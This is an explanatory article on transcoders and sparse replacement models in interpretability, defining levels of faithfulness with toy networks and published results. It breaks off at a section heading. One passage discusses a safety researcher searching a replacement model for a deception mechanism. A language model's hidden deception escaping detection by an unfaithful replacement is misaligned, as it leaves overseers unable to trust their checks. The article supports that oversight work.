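# Behavioural and mechanistic faithfulness of sparse replacement models

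## What a sparse replacement model is

A sparse replacement model is a copy of a neural network, usually a language model, in which researchers have replaced some parts with approximations that are easier to interpret. The approximations have more units than the parts they replace, but only a small fraction of those units are active at any moment. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs, trace a computation through the copy and treat the trace as evidence about the original. The value of that evidence depends on how closely the copy resembles the original, and a copy can resemble the original in some respects but not others.

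### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running sum of the initial embedding and the layers' outputs the residual stream, and they say that components "read from" and "write to" it. The network converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

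A layer of the kind described here has two parts. The attention layer moves information between token positions: for each position it computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, called the attention pattern, and adds a weighted sum of linearly transformed vectors from those positions. The MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle are the activations of the layer's neurons. Writing $r^{\ell}$ for the residual stream on entry to layer $\ell$, $x^{\ell}$ for the stream after attention and $y^{\ell}$ for the MLP's output,

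$$x^{\ell} = r^{\ell} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}(r^{\ell}), \qquad y^{\ell} = \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(x^{\ell}), \qquad r^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell} + y^{\ell}.$$

These equations leave out normalisation, a step that divides the stream by a measure of its own size before a component reads it.

An MLP is hard to interpret neuron by neuron. A neuron would be easy to label if it responded only to the word "blue" and changing its activation shifted the output towards or away from blue things, but many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. Neuron activations are also seldom zero, so a reader cannot ignore most neurons on a given input. The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, so that each neuron takes part in representing many concepts. *Understanding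 AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still treats superposition as a hypothesis and cites work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even when there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

### From autoencoders to transcoders

Researchers first tried to solve the problem with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE takes an activation vector from one place in the network, encodes it as a much longer vector that is mostly zeros, and reconstructs the original from that. Each entry of the long vector is a feature, and many features each respond to a single recognisable concept. An SAE therefore gives a readable list of what the activations at that place contain.

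A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not explain what happens between two points in a model. If one SAE feature sits before an MLP and another after it, the first affects the second through every neuron of the MLP, and each neuron's response depends on the rest of the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one input may show that this feature helps to activate a later one, but not whether English surnames would also help to activate it, or whether Polish surnames would fail to do so in another sentence.

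Their answer was to approximate the MLP itself. A transcoder is a wide, sparsely active layer that receives the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output:

$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{y}(x) = W_{dec}\,a(x) + b_{dec}.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. Each feature $i$ has two vectors. The $i$-th row of $W_{enc}$ is its encoder vector, the direction it reads, which determines how strongly the feature activates. The $i$-th column of $W_{dec}$ is its decoder vector, the direction it writes, scaled by that activation. There are far more features than dimensions in the residual stream: the transcoders used in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of the Qwen-3 language models, have 163,840 features per layer. Training minimises

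$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a(x) \rVert_1 .$$

The first term rewards accurate prediction. The second term, a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the activations, pushes most of them to zero. Training uses this sum instead of a count of active features because the count has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot reduce it.

The gain for tracing is considerable. With transcoders in place of the MLPs, the direct effect of feature $i$ on a later feature $j$ at the same token position, leaving normalisation aside, is

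$$a_i \times (\text{decoder vector of } i) \cdot (\text{encoder vector of } j).$$

Only the activation $a_i$ depends on the input. The dot product is fixed once training ends, so a researcher can compute it without running any text through the network. Transcoder features were also no harder to interpret than SAE features in a blind comparison by Dunefsky and colleagues, who found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder features and 38 of 50 random SAE features.

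Two numbers describe how well a transcoder has met its two training goals. L0 is the average number of features active per token. Reconstruction error is the squared difference between the true and the predicted MLP output, averaged over data and divided by a yardstick. Some researchers divide by the average squared size of the true output. Others divide by its variance, which gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

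$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \bar{y} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the mean output. An FVU of 0 means perfect prediction, and 1 means no improvement on always guessing the mean. The variance is never larger than the average squared size, so the same transcoder can look better under the first convention than under the second. Percentages from different papers are comparable only if the denominators match.

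### Features that write to many layers

The transcoder described so far is a per-layer transcoder (PLT): its features write only to the output of the MLP whose input they read. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a methods paper from the AI company Anthropic, used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) instead. A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and may write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate decoder vector for each. The encoder is

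$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}),$$

where JumpReLU passes a value on unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. The predicted output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ adds up contributions from the features of every layer up to and including $\ell$:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

If only the term with $\ell' = \ell$ remains, the result is a set of PLTs. All layers of a CLT train together, on the sum of a reconstruction loss and a sparsity loss:

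$$L = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L_{\max}} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 \; + \; \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L_{\max}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\left( c \, \lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \rVert \, a_i^{\ell} \right).$$

Here $L_{\max}$ is the number of layers, $N$ is the number of features per layer, $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ is all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ joined end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researchers choose. The tanh function rises from zero and levels off at 1. A strongly active feature therefore adds about $\lambda$ to the penalty however strong it is, which makes the penalty closer to a count of active features than the plain sum is. Multiplying the activation by the decoder norm prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking every activation and enlarging the decoders to compensate. A feature that writes to ten layers is still penalised only once, which favours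 features that span many layers.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest CLT for the small model had 10 million features, a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% and an L0 of 88. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, an error of 21.7% and an L0 of 235. A CLT is larger than a set of PLTs with the same number of features because, for a network with $L_{\max}$ layers, it needs $L_{\max}(L_{\max}+1)/2$ decoder matrices rather than $L_{\max}$. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with 5 million features for the open model Gemma 2 9B would take roughly 3,844 hours on one H100 graphics processor, and they regard PLTs as a workable alternative.

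### Running the replacement

During training, the transcoders at every layer receive the network's true activations. A full replacement model takes that support away. The computation starts from the ordinary token embeddings, and the attention layers run as usual, computing their own patterns. At each MLP, the encoder reads whatever residual stream has arrived, and the transcoder's prediction goes into the stream in place of the MLP's output. With a tilde for quantities inside the replacement,

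$$\tilde{a}^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,\tilde{x}^{\ell}), \qquad \tilde{r}^{\ell+1} = \tilde{x}^{\ell} + \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\tilde{a}^{\ell'} .$$

From the second layer on, $\tilde{x}^{\ell}$ contains the replacement's own earlier output, including its errors. A small error at layer 1 changes the attention patterns and feature activations at layer 2, which adds a new error to the old one. The transcoders then receive inputs unlike any in their training data. Reconstruction error measured on true activations does not capture this effect, so it can be low at every layer even when the final prediction is poor.

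To study a single prompt closely, researchers build a local replacement model. They first run the original network on the prompt and store the attention patterns, the normalisation denominators, and the error $\varepsilon^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$ at every layer and token position. They then replace the MLPs with transcoders, hold the attention patterns and denominators at their stored values, and add $\varepsilon^{\ell}$ back at each layer as a constant. Since $\hat{y}^{\ell} + \varepsilon^{\ell} = y^{\ell}$, every layer receives exactly the same input as in the original network, and the logits match regardless of how good the transcoders are.

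Freezing, unlike adding the errors back, makes the local replacement model linear except for each feature's own activation threshold. An attention layer with a fixed pattern only takes weighted sums of linearly transformed vectors, and normalisation with a fixed denominator only multiplies by a constant. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the same method beyond language models, to the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], for one prompt at one step of the process that turns noise into a picture. The features in its replacement model interact linearly as long as the same set of them stays active.

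The stored constants come from one prompt, so they would no longer match the true attention patterns, denominators and errors on another prompt, or after a researcher alters an activation in the middle of the network. Ameisen and colleagues compare the construction to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model's computation on its prompt. It has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features at each token position, the output logits under study, and the error nodes, which stand for the constants $\varepsilon^{\ell}$. An edge gives the direct linear effect of one node on another. For a source feature $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ and token position $c_s$, and a target feature $t$ at layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$,

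$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\!\top} J_{(c_s,\ell) \to (c_t,\ell_t)} \, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t} .$$

The sum runs over the layers that $s$ writes to before $t$ reads. The matrix $J$ carries what $s$ wrote to the place where $t$ reads it, either directly along the residual stream or through attention layers with frozen patterns. If the residual stream is the only route, and normalisation again drops out, $J$ is the identity and the edge reduces to the activation times a dot product, as with PLTs. The edges into a feature sum to its total input before the threshold, so the graph fully accounts for each feature's activation.

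Researchers hold the MLP outputs constant when computing $J$, so an effect that passes through an intermediate feature appears only as a path of two or more edges. Such indirect effects are called knock-on effects when they result from intervening on the source.

Ameisen and colleagues used a graph to explain why the 18-layer model continues "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One path starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and leads through features that promote the names of sports in general. Another starts at the name and leads through features related to basketball. The raw graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so producing such a simple picture requires pruning and manual grouping. The standard pruning procedure keeps the nodes that carry about 80% of the total influence on the output, which reduces the number of nodes roughly tenfold and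 edges roughly 500-fold.

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any explanation that reaches one stops there. Frozen attention leaves another gap. When a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part of the computation.

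### Representation and computation

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note by a co-author of *Circuit Tracing*, argues that the move from SAEs to transcoders, which at first seemed a technical convenience, was a larger step than researchers, including Olah himself, had appreciated. An SAE models representation, and its features are directions for describing activations that already exist. If the features are readable and account for the activations, the description is valid. It may be an awkward basis for understanding what the network does next, but it doesn't cover how the network produced the activations. A transcoder models computation, so it has its own rule for getting from input to output, and that rule can be wrong even where the outputs are right.

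Suppose an MLP's output depends only on a quantity $B$ in its input, and that another quantity $A$ always equals $B$ in the training text. A transcoder whose feature reads $A$ will reconstruct the output perfectly on that text. It will be sparse, and its feature may be easy to label. But it describes a dependence on $A$ that the MLP does not have, so its output will differ from the MLP's when $A$ and $B$ differ. An SAE on the MLP's output could not make this mistake, because it does not read the MLP's input or describe how the output depends on it.

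Olah compares the situation to sorting algorithms, many of which return the same sorted list by different steps. But two sorting programs that had to hold the same contents in memory after every step would probably have to be the same program. Transcoders work under a similar constraint, since each must match the network's true activations after a single layer of nonlinearity. This leaves much less room for a different mechanism than training on final outputs alone would. Some room remains, as the case of $A$ and $B$ shows within a single layer. Olah treats simplicity as a separate concern. A transcoder might capture the right mechanism in a needlessly complicated way, for instance by using many separate features where the network has one continuous quantity. This makes the transcoder harder to interpret but does not make the conclusions false.

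A replacement model is behaviourally faithful if its outputs agree with the network's on a stated set of inputs, and mechanistically faithful if it produces those outputs in the same way. In practice, researchers test mechanistic faithfulness by intervening on both models and comparing the responses. The distinction matters most when someone wants to draw a conclusion about the network from something missing in the replacement. Barez and colleagues take the example of a safety researcher who searches a replacement model for a mechanism of deception and finds none. This result supports a claim about the network only if the two models compute their outputs in the same way, which matching outputs cannot establish. Between behavioural and mechanistic faithfulness there are other properties that a replacement may or may not reproduce, such as the activations at each layer and each layer's sensitivity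 to small changes in its input. A report that a replacement model is "faithful" is therefore incomplete unless it states which properties of the network the model reproduces.

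## Five levels of agreement and how they come apart

Any claim that a replacement model agrees with a network rests on two choices: which inputs or interventions researchers apply to both models, and which quantities they then compare. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, a mathematical theory of when one causal model is a simplified description of another, give such claims a common form. An intervention $i$ is anything a researcher sets in a model before running it, from the input to the value of an internal activation. If $M_i$ and $R_i$ are the resulting states of the network and the replacement, their disagreement is

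$$\mathbb{E}_{i \sim P}\big[\, d(M_i, R_i) \,\big],$$

where $P$ is a probability distribution over interventions and $d$ is a distance between states. A researcher may also replace the average with another summary, such as the largest distance. Geiger and colleagues leave these choices open because users have different needs: someone concerned with safety may require near-perfect agreement on a few kinds of input and care less about the rest.

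Work on sparse replacement models relies on five main kinds of comparison: final outputs, intermediate activations, local gradients, responses to counterfactual inputs, and causal path structure. Even a network small enough to check by hand can have a replacement that agrees with it on some of these and not others.

### The network and the five definitions

The network receives a number $x$ and computes

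$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(2h - 1).$$

The network's residual stream has one slot for $x$ and another for $h$. The second layer could read either, but it reads only $h$. The data consist of two inputs. At $x = -1$ the network computes $h = 0$ and $y = 0$, and at $x = 1$ it computes $h = 1$ and $y = 1$.

Output agreement requires the two models to give the same final output on every input in a stated set $D$:

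$$R(p) = M(p) \quad \text{for every } p \in D.$$

For a language model, $D$ is a sample of text and the outputs are next-token probabilities. Real replacements never match these probabilities exactly, so researchers report the average KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical, or the share of prompts on which both models rank the same token first. In the small example, the replacement R1 computes $h = 0$ and $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. It returns 0 and 1 on the two data points, as the network does, but at $x = 1$ its $h$ is 0 and the network's is 1.

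Activation agreement requires equality at every layer on the same inputs:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell}(p) = y^{\ell}(p) \quad \text{for every } p \in D \text{ and every layer } \ell.$$

The usual measure is reconstruction error, and anyone making a claim about it has to specify whether the transcoders received the network's true activations or the replacement's own. R2 computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(h)$, which gives the right $h$ and $y$ at both data points. Near $x = 1$, however, the network's output rises by 2 for each unit increase in $x$, while R2's rises by 1.

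Gradient agreement compares these sensitivities. The Jacobian $J^{\ell}(p)$ is the matrix of derivatives of a layer's outputs with respect to its inputs, taken at the activations that prompt $p$ produces, and the requirement is

$$\hat{J}^{\ell}(p) = J^{\ell}(p) \quad \text{for every } p \in D \text{ and every layer } \ell.$$

A derivative describes the response to a vanishingly small change, so this level concerns the immediate surroundings of the data. Olah's reason for comparing Jacobians instead of weights is that a researcher can reorder a layer's neurons, or double a ReLU neuron's input weights and halve its output weights, without changing what the layer computes or its Jacobian. R3 computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(2h - 1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h - 2)$. The extra term is zero until $h$ exceeds 2, so R3 has the right values and slopes on the data. At $x = 3$, however,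 R3 gives 3 and the network gives 5.

Counterfactual agreement extends the comparison to a set $C$ of inputs outside the data:

$$R(p) = M(p) \quad \text{for every } p \in C.$$

The set might contain text from an unfamiliar domain, or ordinary prompts with one word altered. With altered prompts, researchers can compare changes as well as outputs, setting $R(p') - R(p)$ against $M(p') - M(p)$ for an original $p$ and its edited version $p'$. R4 computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$, so its second layer takes $x$ as input instead of $h$. When $x$ is positive, $h$ equals $x$, so R4's formula for $y$ gives the same value as the network's. When $x$ is zero or negative, both give 0. R4 therefore matches the network's $h$ and $y$ on every input, and so for any choice of $C$.

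Path agreement concerns which variables depend directly on which others. Geiger and colleagues call a variable $A$ a parent of a variable $B$ if changing $A$ can change $B$ while all the other variables are held fixed. A causal path is a chain of such links. Two models agree at this level if each variable has the same parents in both, so the comparison must cover combinations of internal values that no input produces. Researchers create these combinations by clamping, which means fixing a variable at a chosen value and letting the rest of the model run. The only parent of $y$ is $h$ in the network and $x$ in R4. Clamping $h$ to 0 while $x$ is 1 therefore lowers the network's output to $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 0$ but leaves R4's output at 1.

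Adding a vector to the residual stream partway through a network combines the last two levels. The later layers receive a counterfactual input, a state that ordinary text did not produce. The vector also changes only some parts of the stream, so the response gives information about which parts the later layers use.

| Model | Second layer computes | $y$ at $x=-1$ and $x=1$ | $h$ at $x=1$ | Slope of $y$ in $x$ at $x=1$ | $y$ at $x=3$ | Second layer's Jacobian in $(x, h)$ at $x=1$ | $y$ at $x=1$ with $h$ clamped to 0 |
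|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | $\mathrm{ReLU}(2h-1)$ | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | (0, 2) | 0 |
| R1 | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| R2 | $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| R3 | $\mathrm{ReLU}(2h-1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h-2)$ | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | (0, 2) | 0 |
| R4 | $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | (2, 0) | 1 |

R4 has the form of a cross-layer transcoder feature that reads the stream at the first layer and writes to the second layer's output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a small Boolean network for which training produces this kind of shortcut.

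The clamping test in the last column is what Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention. A researcher runs a model on a base input but fixes some internal variables at the values they take on a source input. Here the base is $x = 1$, and the clamped value $h = 0$ comes from the source $x = -1$. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which both models give the same output. The two data points allow four combinations of base and source. R4 matches the network only on the two in which base and source are the same input, so its accuracy is 50%. On those two alone, the measure reduces to ordinary output accuracy, and R4 scores 100%.

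R2 and R3 score 100% on all four combinations, although R2 has the wrong slope and R3 is wrong at $x = 3$. This is because $h$ is only ever 0 or 1 in the data, and both replacements respond correctly to those values. Clamping $h$ to 3 would reveal these errors, because the network would give 5 and both replacements would give 3. Swapping in values from real inputs keeps an experiment realistic, but it tests the replacement only within the range those inputs cover.

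### What a claim about gradients has to specify

The slope of R4's output with respect to its input is 2 at $x = 1$, the same as the network's. Its second layer nevertheless has the wrong Jacobian. The chain rule shows how both can be true:

$$\frac{dy}{dx} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial y}{\partial h}\cdot\frac{dh}{dx}.$$

The first term is the direct effect of $x$ on the second layer, and the other is its effect through $h$. The sum is $0 + 2 \times 1$ for the network and $2 + 0 \times 1$ for R4. An end-to-end gradient adds the contributions of all paths, so it can be right even when the division among paths is entirely wrong. But if every layer's Jacobian matches, then by the chain rule the end-to-end gradient matches too.

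Whether two Jacobians agree also depends on the score. Jacobian alignment, a common measure, flattens each Jacobian into a vector and takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which ignores their lengths. R4's second-layer Jacobian of (2, 0) is perpendicular to the network's (0, 2), so its alignment is 0. R2's Jacobian of (0, 1) points in the same direction as the network's, so its alignment is 1, although R2 is half as sensitive. A claim that gradients agree is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the function, its inputs, the points at which researchers took the derivatives, and whether the score takes size into account.

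### Which levels imply others

If the replacement's activations exactly match the network's at every layer, including the last, then its outputs match on the same inputs, because it uses the network's procedure for turning the final residual stream into probabilities. R1 shows that matching outputs do not imply matching activations at every layer.

Whether two functions with equal values also have equal gradients depends on the shape of the set on which they agree. If they agree throughout an open region, meaning a set in which every point has some room around it in every direction, their gradients are equal wherever they exist in that region, because a derivative depends only on values arbitrarily close to the point. R3 and the network, for example, have the same values and slopes for all $x$ below 2. This does not imply agreement outside the region, and the two functions differ as soon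 as $x$ passes 2. Agreement at isolated points does not guarantee equal gradients, as R2 shows. Equal gradients at the data points do not guarantee equal values either, since adding a constant to a function leaves its gradients unchanged.

There are finitely many prompts of any given length, and each produces one set of activations, so text gives only isolated points at which to compare a transcoder with an MLP. The transcoder could in principle match the MLP at all of these points and still have the wrong Jacobian at every one. With plenty of data, this is less likely in directions where the activations vary a lot, because a wrong slope would soon produce a wrong value at a neighbouring point. In directions where the activations hardly vary, the data barely constrain the slope.

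R4 is an extreme case of this. It agrees with the network on the whole input line, which is open, so their end-to-end slopes also match. But the second layer's input is the pair $(x, h)$, and running the model on every real $x$ produces only pairs on the curve $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which has no interior in the plane. The second layers of R4 and the network agree on this curve but differ almost everywhere off it where either is active. Clamping $h$ reveals the difference because it moves the pair off the curve.

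Counterfactual agreement in outputs does not imply activation agreement either. If R4 also had $h = 0$ at all times, its outputs would still be right for every $x$. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs a comparable pair of systems with random noise: a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, and a chain in which signals only move forward. At a particular delay after the input, both have exactly the same output probabilities, so setting the input and reading the output at that delay cannot tell them apart, however many trials are run. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials. The original R4 is harder to detect because its $h$ has the right value for every input, so a researcher would have to intervene on $h$ rather than just record it.

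Gradients give partial information about paths. If an entry of a layer's Jacobian is nonzero at some point, the corresponding output depends on the corresponding input, but a zero entry does not rule out dependence at other points. At $x = -1$ the second layer's Jacobian is (0, 0) for both R4 and the network, because neither layer is active there. Comparing them only at that point would show perfect agreement, even though one layer takes $x$ as input and the other takes $h$.

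A replacement model agrees with the network at all five levels if each of its layers computes the same function as the network's corresponding layer for every possible state of the residual stream. The two models then agree on every input and under every clamp. No experiment can check every state, and researchers disagree about how much of this equivalence is needed for two models to count as using the same mechanism.

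### Why the levels are not a ladder

A replacement can have the right causal paths and still compute the wrong values, so the five levels are not steps of increasing strictness. Paths describe which connections exist, not how strong they are. For example, a replacement could keep $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ but halve the second layer's output, so that $y = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{ReLU}(2h - 1)$. Every variable has the same parents as before, but the output at $x = 1$ is 0.5 instead of 1. The second layer's fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) on the two data points is 0.5, which is a poor reconstruction.

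Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found something similar in a real language model, Google's open Gemma 3 4B. They built a replacement model without learning any new features, by keeping the 50 or so most strongly active neurons of each MLP on each token and setting the others to zero. The remaining neurons kept their original input and output directions. The reconstruction was worse than always predicting the mean (FVU above 1). But in the late layers, the pruned MLPs' Jacobians matched the originals' at least as well as a trained transcoder's did.

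They then passed the pruned output through a single trained linear map. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions fell below that of the transcoders, but FVU remained substantially higher. Adding more to the map lowered FVU without improving KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the linear map was optimised for KL divergence as well as reconstruction, while the standard transcoder objective contains only reconstruction and sparsity. Even so, the two measures can rank the same replacements in opposite orders. Squared error counts a mistake equally in every direction of the residual stream, but later layers are much more sensitive to some directions than to others.

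Whole language models can also give similar answers, or have similar internal measurements, without relying on the same sentences in their input. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines when an open model can stand in for a closed one that researchers cannot inspect. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues asked eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages, recorded how strongly each favoured one answer over the other, and measured how that preference changed when they deleted one sentence at a time. For each pair of models they calculated $r^2$, the squared correlation, which is 1 when one model's numbers predict the other's perfectly. The median was 0.72 for the preferences and 0.45 for the effects of deletion. Among the open models, the average attention paid to each sentence agreed closely (median 0.90), but attention in one model barely predicted the effects of deletion in another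 (0.005).

Part of the gap between 0.72 and 0.45 comes from models agreeing on which answer is correct. The gap narrows when Chlenski and colleagues separate the questions by their true answers, and it reverses on questions that both models answer correctly. The models they compared were also trained separately, whereas a replacement model keeps the original network's embeddings and attention layers and learns to match its activations. Its levels of agreement may therefore correspond more closely than those of two unrelated models.

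Training alone can also produce networks that behave identically but differ internally. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a binary sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. For each network, they then searched for the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer. A set qualified if replacing its units' values with those from another sequence changed the output accordingly more than 90% of the time. The smallest set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

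### Sufficiency and mechanistic faithfulness

Ameisen and colleagues evaluate attribution graphs for interpretability, sufficiency and mechanistic faithfulness. Interpretability concerns whether people can understand the features and the graph. The other two depend on different levels of agreement.

Sufficiency is the extent to which a graph accounts for the network's behaviour. The strictest measure is output agreement: researchers run the full replacement model, in which errors compound, and check whether its most likely next token is also the network's. Two more lenient measures give credit for partial explanations by calculating how much of a graph's influence comes from features and how much from error nodes. Researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The influence of one node on another is then the sum, over all paths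 between them, of the product of the edges on each path. Writing $A$ for the matrix of rescaled edges and $I$ for the identity matrix, the matrix of influences is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from tokens or features, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence. Suppose a graph consists of one path from a token through two features to the output, and error nodes supply a fifth of the input at each of the three steps. The completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is $0.8^3$, or about 0.51, because errors at successive steps compound.

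Mechanistic faithfulness here means the extent to which the network uses the mechanisms in the graph. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues make the same change to the local replacement model and to the network. For each model, they subtract the activations without the change from the activations with it, then compare the two differences at every later layer. They distinguish this from a test of necessity, which establishes whether the network fails without a given component. When several mechanisms contribute to an answer in parallel, the network may still give that answer after losing any one of them, even though it normally uses them all.

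A graph can have either sufficiency or mechanistic faithfulness without the other. R4 reconstructs everything exactly, so its graph at $x = 1$ has no errors and both scores are 1. But the graph leads from $x$ to $y$ without passing through $h$, a path that the network does not have. The version of the network with a halved second layer has the right path, but an error node has to supply half of its output.

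For a local replacement model, agreement in outputs and activations on its own prompt is not evidence of faithfulness, because the error constants guarantee it. Ameisen and colleagues describe this as agreement under perturbations of size zero. Even R1 matches the network on every value at $x = 1$ if we add a constant error of 1 to its $h$. But if a researcher then lowers $h$ from 1 to 0, the network's output drops from 1 to 0 and the corrected R1 still gives 1.

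## Agreement of final outputs

A local replacement model matches the network's outputs on its prompt by construction, so output agreement is informative only for a full replacement model. Researchers run the full replacement model and the original network on the same text and compare their next-token probabilities, usually with one of three measures. The results can differ greatly between measures, even for the same pair of models.

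### Top-1 match, KL divergence and change in loss

Top-1 match is the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first. It is easy to understand but does not measure agreement on the rest of the distribution.

KL divergence takes in all the probabilities. If the network gives token $t$ the probability $p(t)$ and the replacement gives it $q(t)$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}.$$

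The KL divergence weights each token by the network's probability for it, so it is large when the replacement gives very little probability to a token to which the network gives high probability. With natural logarithms, a KL divergence of $D$ means that the replacement's probability for tokens sampled from the network is lower than the network's by a geometric average factor of $e^D$.

Change in cross-entropy loss brings in real text. A model's loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so the change from network to replacement is

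$$\Delta L = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \text{text}}\big[\log p(t) - \log q(t)\big].$$

Suppose a prompt has three possible next tokens, and the two models give them these probabilities:

| Token | Network $p$ | Replacement $q$ | Contribution to KL | Change in loss if this token comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.294 | −0.588 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.538 | 1.792 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.277 | 1.386 |

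The network and the replacement both rank A first, so top-1 match is perfect. But the KL divergence is 0.52, so the replacement's probabilities for the network's tokens are too low by a factor of about 1.7 on average. Top-1 match can also fail when the KL divergence is small, if two tokens are nearly tied. If the network gives A and B probabilities of 0.40 and 0.39 and the replacement swaps them, the top token changes but the KL divergence is only about 0.00025.

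The change in loss depends on how the text actually continues. If A, B and C follow with the network's own probabilities, the average change is 0.52, equal to the KL divergence. If A follows 73.5% of the time, B 15.9% and C 10.6%, the average change is zero, although the KL divergence is still 0.52. If A is more frequent still, the average change is negative, meaning that the replacement predicts the text better than the network does. Because a replacement model is supposed to reproduce the network, even this improvement is a departure from its target.

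### A 50% match on an 18-layer model

Ameisen and colleagues used top-1 match to evaluate the CLTs for their 18-layer research model. With the largest CLT, the replacement model's top token matched the network's on 50% of prompts. This share rose with the number of features, and it was higher for CLTs than for PLTs or for the network's own neurons with the weaker activations set to zero.

The prompts were random passages from a public text collection, but Ameisen and colleagues kept only those on which the network predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude trivial predictions. This makes the test harder. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the top token has a probability of at least 0.8, any other has at most 0.2, so their logits differ by at least $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. A replacement has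 to distort that gap by at least as much to change the top token. Below 80% confidence the gap can be close to zero, so a slight distortion may be enough.

Keeping only correct predictions probably has the opposite effect, since networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong. Because the network is right on every prompt in the set, the 50% is the replacement's accuracy on those prompts, and the test doesn't show whether the replacement would repeat the network's mistakes.

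The other reason for the low figure is that errors compound over 17 layers of transcoder output (the research model has no MLP in its first layer). Ameisen and colleagues call this a "hard" evaluation because one error in any layer can ruin the final prediction. The same replacement would probably score higher on unfiltered text, but the 50% figure isn't enough to calculate how much higher.

### A 98.7% match on memory prompts

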